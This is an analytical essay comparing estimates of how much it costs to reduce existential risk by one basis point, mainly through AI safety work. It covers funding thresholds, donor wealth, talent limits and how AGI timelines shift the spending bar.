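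Sempere's mean of $94 billion may be unstable. The standard deviation of his prices is $70 trillion, about 750 times the mean, which suggests that a few extreme draws dominate the mean. He recommends describing probabilities with beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1. A beta distribution with 90% of its weight between 0.01% and 2% puts so much weight near zero that the average of one divided by the risk removed is infinite. Using this distribution for the risk, and curves symmetrical on a logarithmic scale for the other inputs, almost exactly reproduces the average yield Sempere reports, so he probably did something similar. If so, the mean only reflects how close to zero the simulation's draws happened to fall, and another run could produce a very different figure.

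A funder with a fixed sum should average basis points per dollar. This avoids the problem, because a scenario where the researchers achieve nothing counts as zero. Sempere's mean yield is 0.136 bp per $1 million, or $7.4 million per basis point. This price is lower than the median because the donor gains a great deal in scenarios where a small field has achieved a lot.

That makes the average yield sensitive to the most optimistic estimates of how much risk the field has removed. If the field cannot have removed more than 0.5%, many of the scenarios that produce the high average disappear. The rate also can't hold for large sums. Sempere's central inputs imply that the whole field had cost only about $800 million, so another $1 billion would more than double total spending.

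### How many people work on AI safety?

The size of the field is the easiest of the four inputs to check. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. It based these figures on an intuitive guess for each organisation, informed by staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

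Sempere's range of 300 to 10,000 people is centred on about 1,700 on a logarithmic scale. If the other inputs stay the same, counting only the 600 technical researchers lowers his median from $27 million per basis point to about $8 million, and counting all 1,100 people lowers it to about $15 million. Counting all 1,100 seems fairer, because Sempere estimated the risk removed by the AI safety community, and people who work on policy may have contributed to that.

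The count may be too low. It includes only 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, and one reader thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40. Another noticed that the author's estimates for past years kept rising, because each update found people who had long been in the field, and thought the true figure might therefore be 50% to 100% higher. Sempere chose his upper limit of 10,000 to include people whose research is useful for AI safety but who don't call it that. Anyone who leaves those people out should also leave out the risk they have removed, which would cancel some of the fall in the price per basis point.

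The same counts support SoGive's doubt about career length, because most people in a fast-growing field have joined recently. If the field grew steadily from 400 to 1,100 people over three years and nobody left, the average person has been in it for about three years, which is the bottom of Sempere's range. That would lower the price by roughly another third. But including managers, offices and computing power as well as salaries raises the cost per person, and a cost of $300,000 a year would about triple the price. None of these corrections matters as much as the amount of risk removed. If 1,100 people have each cost $100,000 a year for three years, the field has cost $330 million, so the price is $330 million per basis point if they have removed one, and $3.3 million if they have removed a hundred.

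### If the field has done harm

Sempere assumes in his model that the AI safety community has reduced risk, but he isn't certain that it has. By warning that AI could become extremely powerful, the community may have attracted people who mainly wanted that power. He points out that the rationality community, which overlaps with AI safety, was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these companies' success drew in imitators with fewer scruples. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* quotes a speaker who shared this concern and thought that effective altruists had paid little attention to it. The speaker also thought that talking a lot about biological risks could backfire in a similar way.

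Sempere counted only the positive part of the effect, reasoning that technical research is relatively harmless. This choice can greatly lower the estimated cost per basis point. Suppose the field has cost $500 million, with a 60% chance that it has removed 20 bp of risk and a 40% chance that it has added 20 bp. On average it has removed 4 bp, at $125 million per bp. Counting only the case where it removed 20 bp gives $25 million per bp. If both cases were equally likely, the average reduction would be zero and the cost per basis point would be undefined.

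Averaging prices gives an even worse answer here. The harmful case has a "price" of minus $25 million per basis point, so the average of the two prices is only $5 million. The possibility of harm should make the field look five times more expensive, but averaging prices makes it look five times cheaper. Averaging basis points per dollar gives the correct answer here too.

Donors could respond to the danger by choosing work that seems unlikely to do harm. Sempere's example is interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside AI systems, although he accepts that even this draws attention to AI. Donors could also accept some risk of doing harm, or argue that the damage is already done because everybody has now heard that AI is powerful. The last argument is convincing for harm caused by publicity. It also means that the field's record may be a poor guide to the effect of additional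 donations, which is a problem for any model based on that record.

### Microdooms

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates how many microdooms one more person working in AI safety would avert. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so 100 microdooms make one basis point. The post calculates this in three ways, each assuming a field of 350 people and an existential risk from AI of more than 20%.

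In the simplest version, growing the workforce from 350 to 10,000 people would lower risk by ten percentage points, and each new person contributes equally, so one extra career averts about 10 microdooms. In another version, each new person contributes less than the one before. The reduction in risk rises with the logarithm of the workforce until it reaches 20 percentage points at an "ideal" size of 100,000 people, and one extra career at the current size averts 49 microdooms.

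The remaining version describes differences between people already in the field. It assumes that they have collectively removed ten percentage points of risk and that a tenth of them account for 90% of this. The median professional averts 31 microdooms and the average professional 286, which is more than someone at the 90th percentile averts. An employer who could not tell good researchers from mediocre ones would therefore usually get much less than the average from a single hire, but would still get the average over many hires.

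The post gives no cost for a career, but thirty years at $100,000 a year would come to $3 million. At that cost, the version with equal contributions implies about $30 million per basis point, and the version with diminishing returns implies about $6 million. The average existing professional would reduce risk at a cost of about $1 million per basis point, and the median one at about $10 million.

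These prices are low because the assumed effects are large. The version with diminishing returns has no explicit figure for what the field has already achieved, but its curve implies that the first 350 people reduced risk by about ten percentage points, the same as in the version that assumes this outright. That is five times the largest reduction Sempere thought reasonable. If the 350 people had instead reduced risk by 0.2 percentage points, the average professional would avert about 6 microdooms rather than 286, and a basis point would cost roughly $50 million.

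A newer count of the field raises the price here but lowers it in Sempere's model. The version with diminishing returns gives 29 microdooms for the next career if the field has 600 people instead of 350, and 16 if it has 1,100. Going from 350 people to 1,100 raises the price from $6 million to about $19 million per basis point. Sempere's model divides credit for a fixed achievement among everyone in the field, so a smaller field makes a basis point cheaper. This model instead estimates the effect of the next person, who matters less when more people are already there, so it is better suited to a donor who is thinking about the next hire.

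The post concludes more cautiously that an additional professional averts at least one microdoom. At $3 million per career, a basis point would then cost at most $300 million. One reader thought the true effect was probably well below the naive calculations, because others would eventually have done much of the research and most papers have little lasting influence.

### A hypothetical megaproject

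Rethink Priorities (2023) built a model for comparing charitable projects across causes. Users can enter their own probabilities that a project will work, fail or backfire. The model's ready-made examples include an "AI Misalignment Megaproject" that costs between $8 billion and $20 billion. According to a participant in the discussion of the model, the default settings gave this project a 3% chance of success and implied about a 0.6% reduction in existential risk over the next century.

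Sempere restates this as $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, but his conversion is wrong. If 0.6% means 0.6 percentage points, it is 60 bp, and the cost is $133 million to $333 million per basis point. His figures would be right only if the project reduced existential risk by 5,000 bp, or 50 percentage points.

The price may be higher still, because the 0.6% could be a relative reduction. A project with a 3% chance of success removes 0.6 percentage points on average only if success removes about 20 points. That is more than Ord's estimate of total existential risk, and the team behind the model thought it implausible that any single project would remove a significant portion of a threat. According to its overview, the model also measures a project by the proportion of yearly risk the project removes. If the 0.6% is a proportion and the risk from AI is 10%, the project removes 6 bp,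 and each basis point costs $1.3 billion to $3.3 billion.

Neither figure deserves much weight as evidence about real projects. A member of the team told users to "put very little trust in the default parameters", which the researchers had been unable to agree on. The researchers were pessimistic about what money can do because the technical problem of making AI safe may be too hard for any budget to solve, or easy enough that people will solve it without the donor. If its difficulty is somewhere in between, the donor still has to persuade companies and governments to adopt the solution. One commenter thought $8 billion ought to buy more than a 3% chance of success.

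The model also shows how hard it is to estimate an average when a project usually does nothing and occasionally does enormous good or harm. When the model included a long future, users could run 150,000 simulations and find the project beneficial on average, then run another 150,000 and find it harmful. The results became stable only after billions of simulations. Rethink Priorities found that combinations of inputs too rare to fit on its charts could account for a large percentage of the expected value.

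### Institutions, pathogens and food

The Effective Institutions Project, which looks for ways to improve powerful organisations, modelled the effect of spending $100 million on each of ten institutions. A reader was unsure whether this was a single payment or an annual one. If it was annual for a century, work on the Executive Office of the US President would reduce existential risk by only 1.35 basis points (bp) per $1 billion, or about $740 million per basis point. One of the modellers replied that it was a single commitment, which gives about 100 bp per $1 billion for all ten institutions together, or $10 million per basis point. The reader called this quite optimistic. The modeller had mainly wanted to rank the institutions and advised taking the absolute numbers with a "super-extra-giant grain of salt".

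A reader of Ericson's post for SoGive gave an even lower figure, thinking that work to slow AI down could easily remove a basis point for $1 million. The reader believed that the next few years could decide humanity's future and that hardly anyone was doing such work, but gave no calculation. At that rate, $1.7 billion would eliminate all of Ord's one-in-six risk, so the claim is believable, if at all, only for the first small projects in a neglected area.

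Estimates for other risks are rarer. Cotra's estimate of $20 billion per basis point for faster responses to new pathogens is the main one for biosecurity. Sempere considered modelling ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a disaster that destroys normal food production. He had hoped it would be easier to model than AI safety, but found that its effect depends on whether anyone listens to its advice in a crisis and whether somebody else then acts on it. A donor could estimate the probability of each step, but Sempere didn't, so his review contains no price per basis point for resilient foods.

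| Estimate | Date | Method | Risk covered | Cost per bp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of SoGive's post | 2023 | Personal judgement | AI, by slowing it down | $1 million |
| *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* | 2023 | Effect of one extra career, costed here at $3 million | AI | $6 million to $30 million |
| Sempere | Published 2026, built earlier | Field's cost divided by its effect | AI | $7.4 million from the mean yield, $27 million median |
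| Effective Institutions Project | About 2022 | Effect of $100 million on each of ten institutions | All | $10 million |
| Rethink Priorities' default megaproject | 2023 | Judged probabilities for an invented project | AI | $133 million to $333 million, or ten times that if the reduction is relative and AI risk is 10% |
| Duffy's nine less extreme scenarios | 2023 | Judged probabilities for invented projects | All | $140 million to $5 billion |
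| Cotra | 2021 | Effect of developing technology sooner | Pathogens | $20 billion, meant as conservative |

Duffy compared hypothetical $100 million projects with malaria nets. Her scenarios don't estimate the effect of any real project, but she sorted them by how plausible she found them. She rejected as implausible a project that was likely to succeed and would reduce existential risk by an average of 72 bp per $1 billion. Sempere's model estimates that ordinary AI safety research achieves nearly twice that reduction for the same money. Duffy and Sempere disagree about how much a given amount of money can reduce existential risk, and no available data can show which of them is closer to the truth.

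The low prices also tend to apply to smaller sums, while Rethink Priorities' megaproject and Cotra's pathogen research would each absorb billions of dollars. A donor with $1 million and a funder with $10 billion could therefore both be right to use very different rows of the table. To be useful to both, a model would have to show how the price rises with spending, and Sempere's doesn't.

Rethink Priorities has since built a model that does include this. The Cross-Cause Fund, which it launched in 2026, divides donations among funds that work on AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, global health and animal welfare. The model allocates a hypothetical $200 million in steps of $2 million and lowers a fund's score each time to reflect diminishing returns. It also scores each fund under several attitudes to risk, including one that gives extra weight to avoiding harm. But the scores for catastrophic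 risks are in expected years of life saved, which can come from preventing disasters far short of extinction. Converting them into a price per basis point would require knowing how much of each score comes from preventing extinction.

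## How the bar depends on the money available

Whether a funder should pay for a project depends on the funder's budget as well as the project's cost per basis point. A funder with $10 billion and one with $100 billion could both know the exact cost per basis point of every project and still need different bars.

With a fixed budget, buying the cheapest basis points first removes the most risk. Suppose a funder has bought one basis point for $80 million and turned down another for $50 million. If it swapped them, it would remove the same amount of risk and have $30 million left to remove more. Once no such swap is possible, the funder has removed as much risk as its budget allows, and its bar is the price of the most expensive basis point it bought.

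Some donors already use a similar procedure. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the blogger Zvi (2026) describes a new funding platform from Habryka, which uses a method developed for the investor Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Each participant draws a curve for every applicant to show how much they value each additional dollar it receives. Participants then take turns giving to whichever applicant's next dollar they value most. The curves measure each participant's judgment of value rather than the amount of risk reduced, so they don't produce a price per basis point.

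### A worked example

Suppose that spending *S* billion dollars removes this much risk:

risk removed = 300 × ln(1 + *S*/5) basis points

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The 300 and the 5 are invented numbers, chosen so that each dollar removes slightly less risk than the one before. At any level of spending *S*, risk falls at a rate of 300/(5 + *S*) bp per additional $1 billion, so the next basis point costs (5 + *S*)/300 billion dollars.

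| Total spending | Risk removed | Average cost per bp | Marginal cost per bp (the bar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 330 bp | $30 million | $50 million |
| $20 billion | 483 bp | $41 million | $83 million |
| $50 billion | 719 bp | $70 million | $183 million |
| $100 billion | 913 bp | $109 million | $350 million |

If the funder's budget grows from $10 billion to $100 billion, the most it should pay per basis point rises from $50 million to $350 million, but it removes less than three times as much risk. The marginal cost of a basis point also rises from 1.6 times the average cost to 3.2 times.

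If a funder with $20 billion mistakenly uses the average cost of $41 million per basis point as its bar, it will run out of acceptable projects after spending $7.4 billion. It will have removed 273 bp of risk instead of 483, and left $12.6 billion unspent.

A bar that is too loose is even worse here. Suppose the same funder accepts anything up to $350 million per basis point, and projects apply in random order. Funding every project that meets this bar would cost $100 billion, so the funder can pay for only a fifth of them. It removes only about 183 bp of risk, because expensive projects use up money that could have funded cheaper ones.

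*S* has to include the money of everyone who would fund the same projects. If other donors have already spent $20 billion on the best projects, the next basis point costs $83 million, even for a donor with only $1 million. The $17 million cost at the bottom of the curve applies only when no one has funded those projects yet. A donor can still get a basis point for less than $83 million by finding good projects that the others have missed.

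A forum user made a similar point in a discussion that had started from a much more pessimistic assumption, that $100 billion would reduce extinction risk by 0.1% with no diminishing returns. The user thought the world would probably spend about $100 billion on existential risk over the next century regardless of what the user did, so their own efforts would "mainly top up that pot". They expected the next $10 billion to reduce risk by about 1%, or 100 basis points, which is $100 million per basis point. They expected each later $10 billion to do far less, perhaps reducing risk by much less than 0.1%, in which case each basis point would cost more than $1 billion.

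Returns on the invented curve diminish more slowly than this. After donors have spent $20 billion, the next $10 billion also removes about 100 bp. But after they have spent $110 billion, another $10 billion still removes 25 bp, at $400 million per bp. Nobody has the data to say which is more realistic.

Another user replied that people didn't yet understand the field well enough to be confident that the last dollars would do so little. Since a funder should average the basis points removed rather than the prices per basis point, this uncertainty moves the bar towards the optimistic case. If the last $10 billion is equally likely to remove 50 bp (at $200 million each) or 2 bp (at $5 billion each), it removes 26 bp on average, at $385 million each.

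### All the money divided by all the risk

Nobody knows the real curve, so in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* Sempere tries to set limits on the bar without using a curve. For his lower limit, he reasons that it would be a good outcome if the people trying to reduce existential risk spent all their money and brought the risk to zero. He estimates they have $3 billion to $15 billion. The low end reflects Open Philanthropy's roughly $10 billion at the time, not all of which would go to existential risk, and the high end allows for other funders. He puts the risk at 7% to 30% over roughly the next century.

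Dividing the money by the risk gives about $5.4 million per basis point, with a range of $1.5 million to $13.2 million. For example, $10 billion divided by 1,500 bp is $6.7 million. These figures are average costs, and they would be accurate only if the money could remove all of the risk.

With $10 billion and a one-in-six risk (1,667 basis points), Sempere's method gives $6 million per basis point. This is far too low on the invented curve, where $10 billion removes only 330 basis points, at an average cost of $30 million each, and the last one costs $50 million.

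The method still gives a valid minimum for the bar. If funders spend everything and some risk remains, they must have paid more than $6 million per basis point on average. The last basis point cost at least as much as the average, because they bought the cheapest first. So any project that actually removes risk for less than $6 million per basis point deserves funding, however quickly returns diminish. This is why Sempere treats beating the threshold as a very good sign and thinks funders should be eager to pay for such a project. A project that costs more than the threshold may also be good.

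The minimum rises as funders get richer. It also rises as the risk falls, since there are then fewer basis points to spend the same money on. With $10 billion available, the minimum is $3.3 million per basis point if the risk is 30% and $14 million if the risk is 7%. Sempere notes that the minimum would no longer be valid if funders could eliminate the risk and have money left over.

Zhang's friend, who did the same division in 2021, was trying to find the bar itself, so they adjusted the result for marginal spending. The adjustment has to reflect that the money won't remove all the risk and that the last basis point costs more than the average one. On the invented curve with $50 billion, the first correction raises the price from $30 million to $70 million and the second raises it to $183 million, about six times the starting figure. The friend's answer is only about three times $30 million,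 which seems low for both corrections together, though a different curve could justify it.

### The most that humanity could spend

Sempere bases his upper limit on how much humanity could spend on a threat if it tried as hard as it realistically can. If an asteroid were heading straight for Earth, the whole world might work for ten years to deflect it, at a cost of around $1,000 trillion. He doubts that people would ever cooperate so well against AI, pandemics or nuclear war, because those threats are less clear-cut.

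He instead imagines a project that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and reduces the risk of catastrophe from 100% to zero. With values near the middle of these ranges, such as 32 million people earning $63,000 a year for 16 years, the project would cost about $32 trillion, or a third of a year's world output. That is about $3 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points, with a range of $400 million to $23 billion.

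The $3 billion is the median of his simulated results (more precisely, $3.2 billion), and their mean is $6.6 billion. The $5.4 million for the lower threshold is a mean, and the corresponding median is $4.2 million.

The starting risk of 100% matters more. If the same project removed a one-in-six risk, it would cost about $19 billion per basis point, close to Cotra's figure for the pathogen project. The $3 billion is also an average, and a world making this effort would pay more for the last basis points than for the first. So it isn't strictly a maximum, even for humanity as a whole.

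Sempere admits that the limit doesn't logically bind a small donor either. A small group might be willing to pay more because it cooperates better than humanity does or cares more about the distant future. He keeps the limit because he thinks anything that expensive could not solve the problem even if everyone joined in, which suggests gross inefficiency. A donor who funds it may also be falling for Pascal's mugging, in which someone gets money by promising an enormous but extremely unlikely benefit.

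A small donor doesn't need this argument, because its own budget is a much tighter limit. On the invented curve, the bar would not reach $3 billion until donors had spent $895 billion. Sempere recommends using the upper threshold to reject bad projects early, before anyone spends weeks on research.

Sempere's two thresholds are several hundred times apart. The prices given by Zhang, Habryka, Skade and Stein-Perlman all lie between them, as does his own median estimate for AI safety research, $27 million. The thresholds therefore can't be used to choose among these figures, but the lower one shows how the bar should move with the amount of money available, which has changed several times since 2021.

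### How much money there is

80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) estimated that donors had committed $46.1 billion to effective altruism by July 2021. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy accounted for $22.5 billion of this, and the team behind FTX for $16.5 billion. The article warned that the total could easily be wrong by $10 billion. In *The growth of effective altruism*, an 80,000 Hours talk later that year, the speaker said such figures could be off by a factor of five in either direction.

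The $46.1 billion was for all causes, including global health and animal welfare. When Open Philanthropy reset its longtermist bar in January 2023, it assumed that longtermist work would receive 30% to 50% of its funds. Applying that share to the $22.5 billion, and counting all the FTX money as longtermist, gives $23 billion to $28 billion. Skade's $50 billion was therefore about twice what longtermists could expect to have.

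Donors could spend only a little of this money quickly. Sam Bankman-Fried and his co-founders owned most of FTX, and selling a large part of their shares would probably have crashed the price. They were giving away only millions of dollars a year. The whole movement was giving about $420 million a year in early 2020, or roughly 1% of what donors had committed by 2021.

FTX's Future Fund launched in February 2022 and planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By September it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). FTX collapsed in November, and nearly all of the $16.5 billion disappeared. One forum user estimated that the movement's wealth had fallen by 70% since July 2021, then revised this to 55% after Moskovitz confirmed that he had about $11.3 billion, plus $3 billion in his foundation. A 55% fall leaves about $21 billion for all causes. If 30%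 to 50% of Moskovitz's money was for longtermist causes, that share came to $4 billion to $7 billion, well within Sempere's range.

Moskovitz and Tuna have since regained most of what they lost. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion in late 2025, with about $10 billion more in Good Ventures and a further sum in donor-advised funds, which hold money that donors have irrevocably set aside for charity. The total is at least $21 billion, even though, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, the couple have given away more than $5 billion.

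Their giving has grown much faster than their wealth. Berger (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The team expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 and had committed $352 million in August alone. Biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

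Some of these commitments cover several years of spending. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, a research group, $68 million over three. The total committed in a year therefore overstates how much grantees spend that year.

Existential risk reduction also competes with other causes for this money. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell announced that Coefficient Giving would provide $1 billion for global health. Good Ventures wants to spend its assets more quickly (GiveWell, 2025), so the bar for every cause may fall.

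The largest new sums belong to people and organisations that own shares in AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued these pledges at $37.8 billion, based on the company's $380 billion valuation in February 2026 and an estimate that each founder owns about 1.8% of it. Around the same time, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company has since gone public, which should make it easier for them to sell more.

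Anthropic has also contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* counts this contribution among the company's costly decisions. If that means 5% of the whole company, it was worth $19 billion at the February valuation. But neither the fund nor the founders have promised to spend the money on existential risk, and the Amodei siblings, who run the company, have distanced themselves from effective altruism.

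The OpenAI Foundation is even richer, with a 26% stake in OpenAI worth about $130 billion in March 2026. It has pledged $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", which includes model safety and preparing for biological threats but also making AI products safer for young people. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported that the foundation planned to invest at least $1 billion in 2026, in areas including life sciences, jobs and community programmes. In 2024 it paid out about $7.6 million, including roughly $2 million for two AI safety grants.

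| Donor | Owned or pledged | Ready to spend | Directed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | $21 billion | Up to $10 billion in Good Ventures, plus donor-advised funds | Over $1 billion expected for AI safety and $150 million for biosecurity in 2026, including other donors' money |
| Anthropic's co-founders | $37.8 billion in pledges | Unknown, but more since the company went public | No public total |
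| OpenAI Foundation | $130 billion stake, $25 billion pledged | Unknown, as most of its wealth is OpenAI shares | $7.6 million in 2024, at least $1 billion planned for 2026, for all causes |

A single total for "the money available" leaves out these differences. The total could be even larger if OpenAI lists its shares too. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Berger, estimated that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could lead to about $40 billion of giving a year if donors spent 10% of their assets annually, which implies assets of around $400 billion. But before Anthropic's listing, Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this money depended on the listings going ahead, and that only part of it would ever go to reducing existential risk.

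### The lower threshold with current money

The table below repeats Sempere's division with these figures. The first row counts half of Moskovitz and Tuna's $21 billion, the largest share that Open Philanthropy assumed in 2023. The second adds half of the Anthropic founders' pledges. The third counts the full $21 billion, the founders' full pledges and the OpenAI Foundation's full $25 billion pledge, although much of that last pledge will pay for medical research. The last column shows what the bar would be on the invented curve if donors spent the whole sum.

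| Money counted | Total | Threshold at one-in-six risk | Threshold at 30% to 7% risk | Bar on the invented curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Moskovitz and Tuna's | $10.5 billion | $6.3 million | $3.5 million to $15 million | $52 million |
| Plus half of the founders' pledges | $29.4 billion | $18 million | $9.8 million to $42 million | $115 million |
| All of both, plus OpenAI Foundation's pledge | $83.8 billion | $50 million | $28 million to $120 million | $296 million |

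The first row is close to Sempere's $5.4 million, so the recovery in Moskovitz's wealth changes the threshold little by itself. The AI money could raise the maximum acceptable cost per basis point by a factor of eight. A project that costs $40 million per basis point fails the threshold in the first row but passes it in the third at a one-in-six risk.

All the rows leave out money from Anthropic's other employees, everyone at OpenAI, donors such as Tallinn, and most of the OpenAI Foundation's stake. They also use Sempere's risk estimates. Using the 25% median from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security instead would lower the threshold in the first row to $4.2 million.

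The first row is the safest to use for now, since Coefficient Giving is the only large funder in the table already directing large sums to existential risk. The other rows depend on how much the AI companies' shares are worth when their owners sell. Chen asked AI safety funders how likely it was that leading AI companies would lose around 80% of their value within two years. One commenter reported getting an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and said their own guess would have been higher. (In 2021, 80,000 Hours had warned that FTX could easily fall by 80%.) If the founders' pledges lost 80% of their value, the threshold in the second row would drop from $18 million to $8.6 million.

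Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have also invested heavily in AI, so a crash would probably affect several donors at once. Another commenter thought this might matter less than it seems, because money would be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled. That would be true if the crash also reduced the danger, but not if a government took over the same research.

### When people are scarcer than money

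All these calculations assume that funders run out of money before they run out of people who can use it well. In 2021, 80,000 Hours illustrated why that might be false. In its example, a movement has $50 billion and 7,500 members, and its donors employ 30% of them at $100,000 each, for a total of $225 million a year. The donors could withdraw 2% of the $50 billion, or $1 billion, every year without using it up. That would leave them with $775 million a year and nobody else in the movement to employ with it. With $10 billion and 2,500 people, roughly the situation in 2015, the surplus would have been only $125 million a year.

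When people are the scarce resource, funding the cheapest basis points first can be a mistake. Suppose a funder has $1 billion and 1,000 skilled researchers, each of whom can spend a year on one of two kinds of project. A theory project costs $100,000 and reduces existential risk by 0.002 basis points, which works out to $50 million per basis point. A project that needs a lot of computing power costs $1 million and reduces risk by 0.01 basis points, which works out to $100 million per basis point.

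If the funder ranks projects by cost per basis point, every researcher does theory. Together they remove 2 bp for $100 million, and the other $900 million goes unspent because nobody is left to hire. If they all do the computing projects instead, they use the whole $1 billion and remove 10 bp. The computing projects cost twice as much per basis point, but they are the better choice because they remove five times as much risk per researcher. Coefficient Giving seems to reason in a similar way when it encourages grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and for salaries high enough to compete for talented staff.

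A funder can still compare projects by price if it includes what people's time is worth elsewhere. In 2021, the author of the 80,000 Hours estimate would typically have preferred one more good grantmaker, research leader or entrepreneur to an extra $3 million a year in donations, and often to more than $10 million. Take a project that needs $1 million and a year of such a leader's time to remove 0.05 bp. It costs $20 million per basis point in cash. With the leader's year valued at $3 million, it costs $80 million, and at $10 million it costs $220 million. (The FTX collapse made money scarcer, so these values may have been too high for the next few years.)

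In 2026 Coefficient Giving again said that staff time was the main limit on its impact, and it believed there were more promising projects than people to work on them. It expected to keep refusing many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets. To review more proposals with the same staff, it now usually requires approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

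Its AI commitments for 2026 come to roughly $900,000 for each of the 1,100 people counted as working on AI safety in 2025. Some of that money will pay for computing or for several years of work, and the field has probably grown, but the total is still far more than existing staff could absorb as salaries. Much of it must go towards recruiting people and starting organisations. That takes time, so doubling the money in a single year will probably add less risk reduction than a curve based on money alone would imply.

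People are also scarcer in some fields than in others. Biosecurity already had many scientists outside effective altruism whom donors could pay, whereas AI safety had no established field when longtermists began funding it. 80,000 Hours gave this as a reason why it had taken longer to spend money on AI safety. Cotra's team had chosen biosecurity for its last-dollar estimate because of the same difference.

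## How the bar depends on future opportunities and future money

A funder can invest part of its budget and buy basis points of risk reduction later, so this year's projects compete for funding with next year's as well as with each other. Cotra's last-dollar rule is based on this comparison, which a short formula can state exactly.

### Spending now or holding for a year

Suppose a project today costs *P*₀ per basis point, and an extra dollar next year would go to something that costs *P*₁ per basis point. A dollar spent today buys 1/*P*₀ basis points. A dollar held for a year grows to 1 + *r*, where *r* is the return on the funder's investments, but there is a chance *q* that it comes too late to do any good. On average, the held dollar buys

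(1 + *r*) × (1 − *q*) / *P*₁ basis points.

Today's bar is the *P*₀ that makes the two amounts equal:

bar today = *P*₁ / ((1 + *r*) × (1 − *q*))

80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* mentions two ways money can come too late. Humanity may destroy itself first, or people may become so rich and solve so many of their problems that philanthropy can do little more for them.

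If *P*₁ is $200 million, *r* is 7% and *q* is 2%, the bar today is $191 million. The funder should refuse a project at $195 million per basis point, even though it expects to pay $200 million next year, because its money will have grown by then. If *q* is 10% instead, the bar is $208 million, and the funder should pay slightly more now than it would next year. The return and the risk of being late cancel out when *q* is about 6.5%.

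A year's delay changes the bar by only a few percent, but a longer delay can change it a great deal. This is one way that AI timelines, or forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, affect the bar. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The table below assumes that money is useless once AGI arrives, that the chance of arrival is the same every year, and that investments return 7%.

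| Median time to AGI | Chance of arrival each year | Bar today if held money would buy at $200 million per bp next year | Bar today if it would buy at $200 million per bp in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 12.9% | $215 million | $407 million |
| 10 years | 6.7% | $200 million | $203 million |
| 20 years | 3.4% | $194 million | $144 million |
| 30 years | 2.3% | $191 million | $128 million |

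Suppose a funder would otherwise hold its money for ten years. If it expects AGI in five years, it should pay about three times as much per basis point today as if it expects AGI in thirty. If AGI is about ten years away, waiting doesn't make much difference.

### When next year's price is uncertain

Nobody knows what a basis point will cost next year. Suppose it is equally likely to cost $100 million or $1 billion. A funder that saves its $1 billion until then will buy either ten basis points or one. That is 5.5 on average, or one per $182 million, so its bar today is $182 million per basis point, before allowing for *r* and *q*. If it used the average price of $550 million instead, its bar would be about three times too high. It would then accept a project at $400 million per basis point, and its $1 billion would buy 2.5 basis points instead of an expected 5.5.

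With a 7% return, the bar tightens to $173 million if *q* is 2%, and loosens to $189 million if *q* is 10%.

This assumes that the funder's investments do equally well whether basis points turn out to be cheap or expensive. Suppose instead that its money doubles if the price is $1 billion and doesn't grow at all if the price is $100 million. The average return is 50%, which would tighten the bar from $182 million to $121 million if returns were unrelated to prices. But the extra money arrives only when basis points are expensive, so the bar tightens only to $167 million. Philip Trammell's *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020) allows for this kind of connection in a more general model, where the interest rate, the discount rate and the cost of what the philanthropist is buying can all vary together. The connection matters to anyone who holds shares in AI companies, since a boom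 in those shares also enriches other donors who may bid for the same projects.

### What loosens or tightens the bar now

Expecting many new donors justifies accepting a higher cost per basis point now, because the newcomers will fund the cheapest projects and leave more expensive ones for everyone else. Jeff Kaufman, who usually gives away half his income, considered drawing on his savings for this reason at the end of 2025. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman (2025) imagines that he has $200,000 to give and that other people will give his favourite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. He could split his money evenly between the two years or give it all now. Moving the second $100,000 to this year would increase the charity's income by 9% this year, whereas giving it next year would increase that year's income by only 1%. If the charity's results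 grow with the logarithm of its income, that $100,000 does nearly nine times as much good now as it would next year.

Grilo replied that large funders ought to prevent such big differences. They can move their own spending from years when an extra dollar does little to years when it does more, until the difference disappears. He would be surprised if they had misjudged the coming money so badly that cost-effectiveness fell sharply between 2025 and 2026. The amount of new money also depends on the cause. Another commenter, David Manheim, doubted that money from Anthropic's staff would help a group like Pause AI, which campaigns to halt AI development. A funder of such groups has less reason to loosen its bar.

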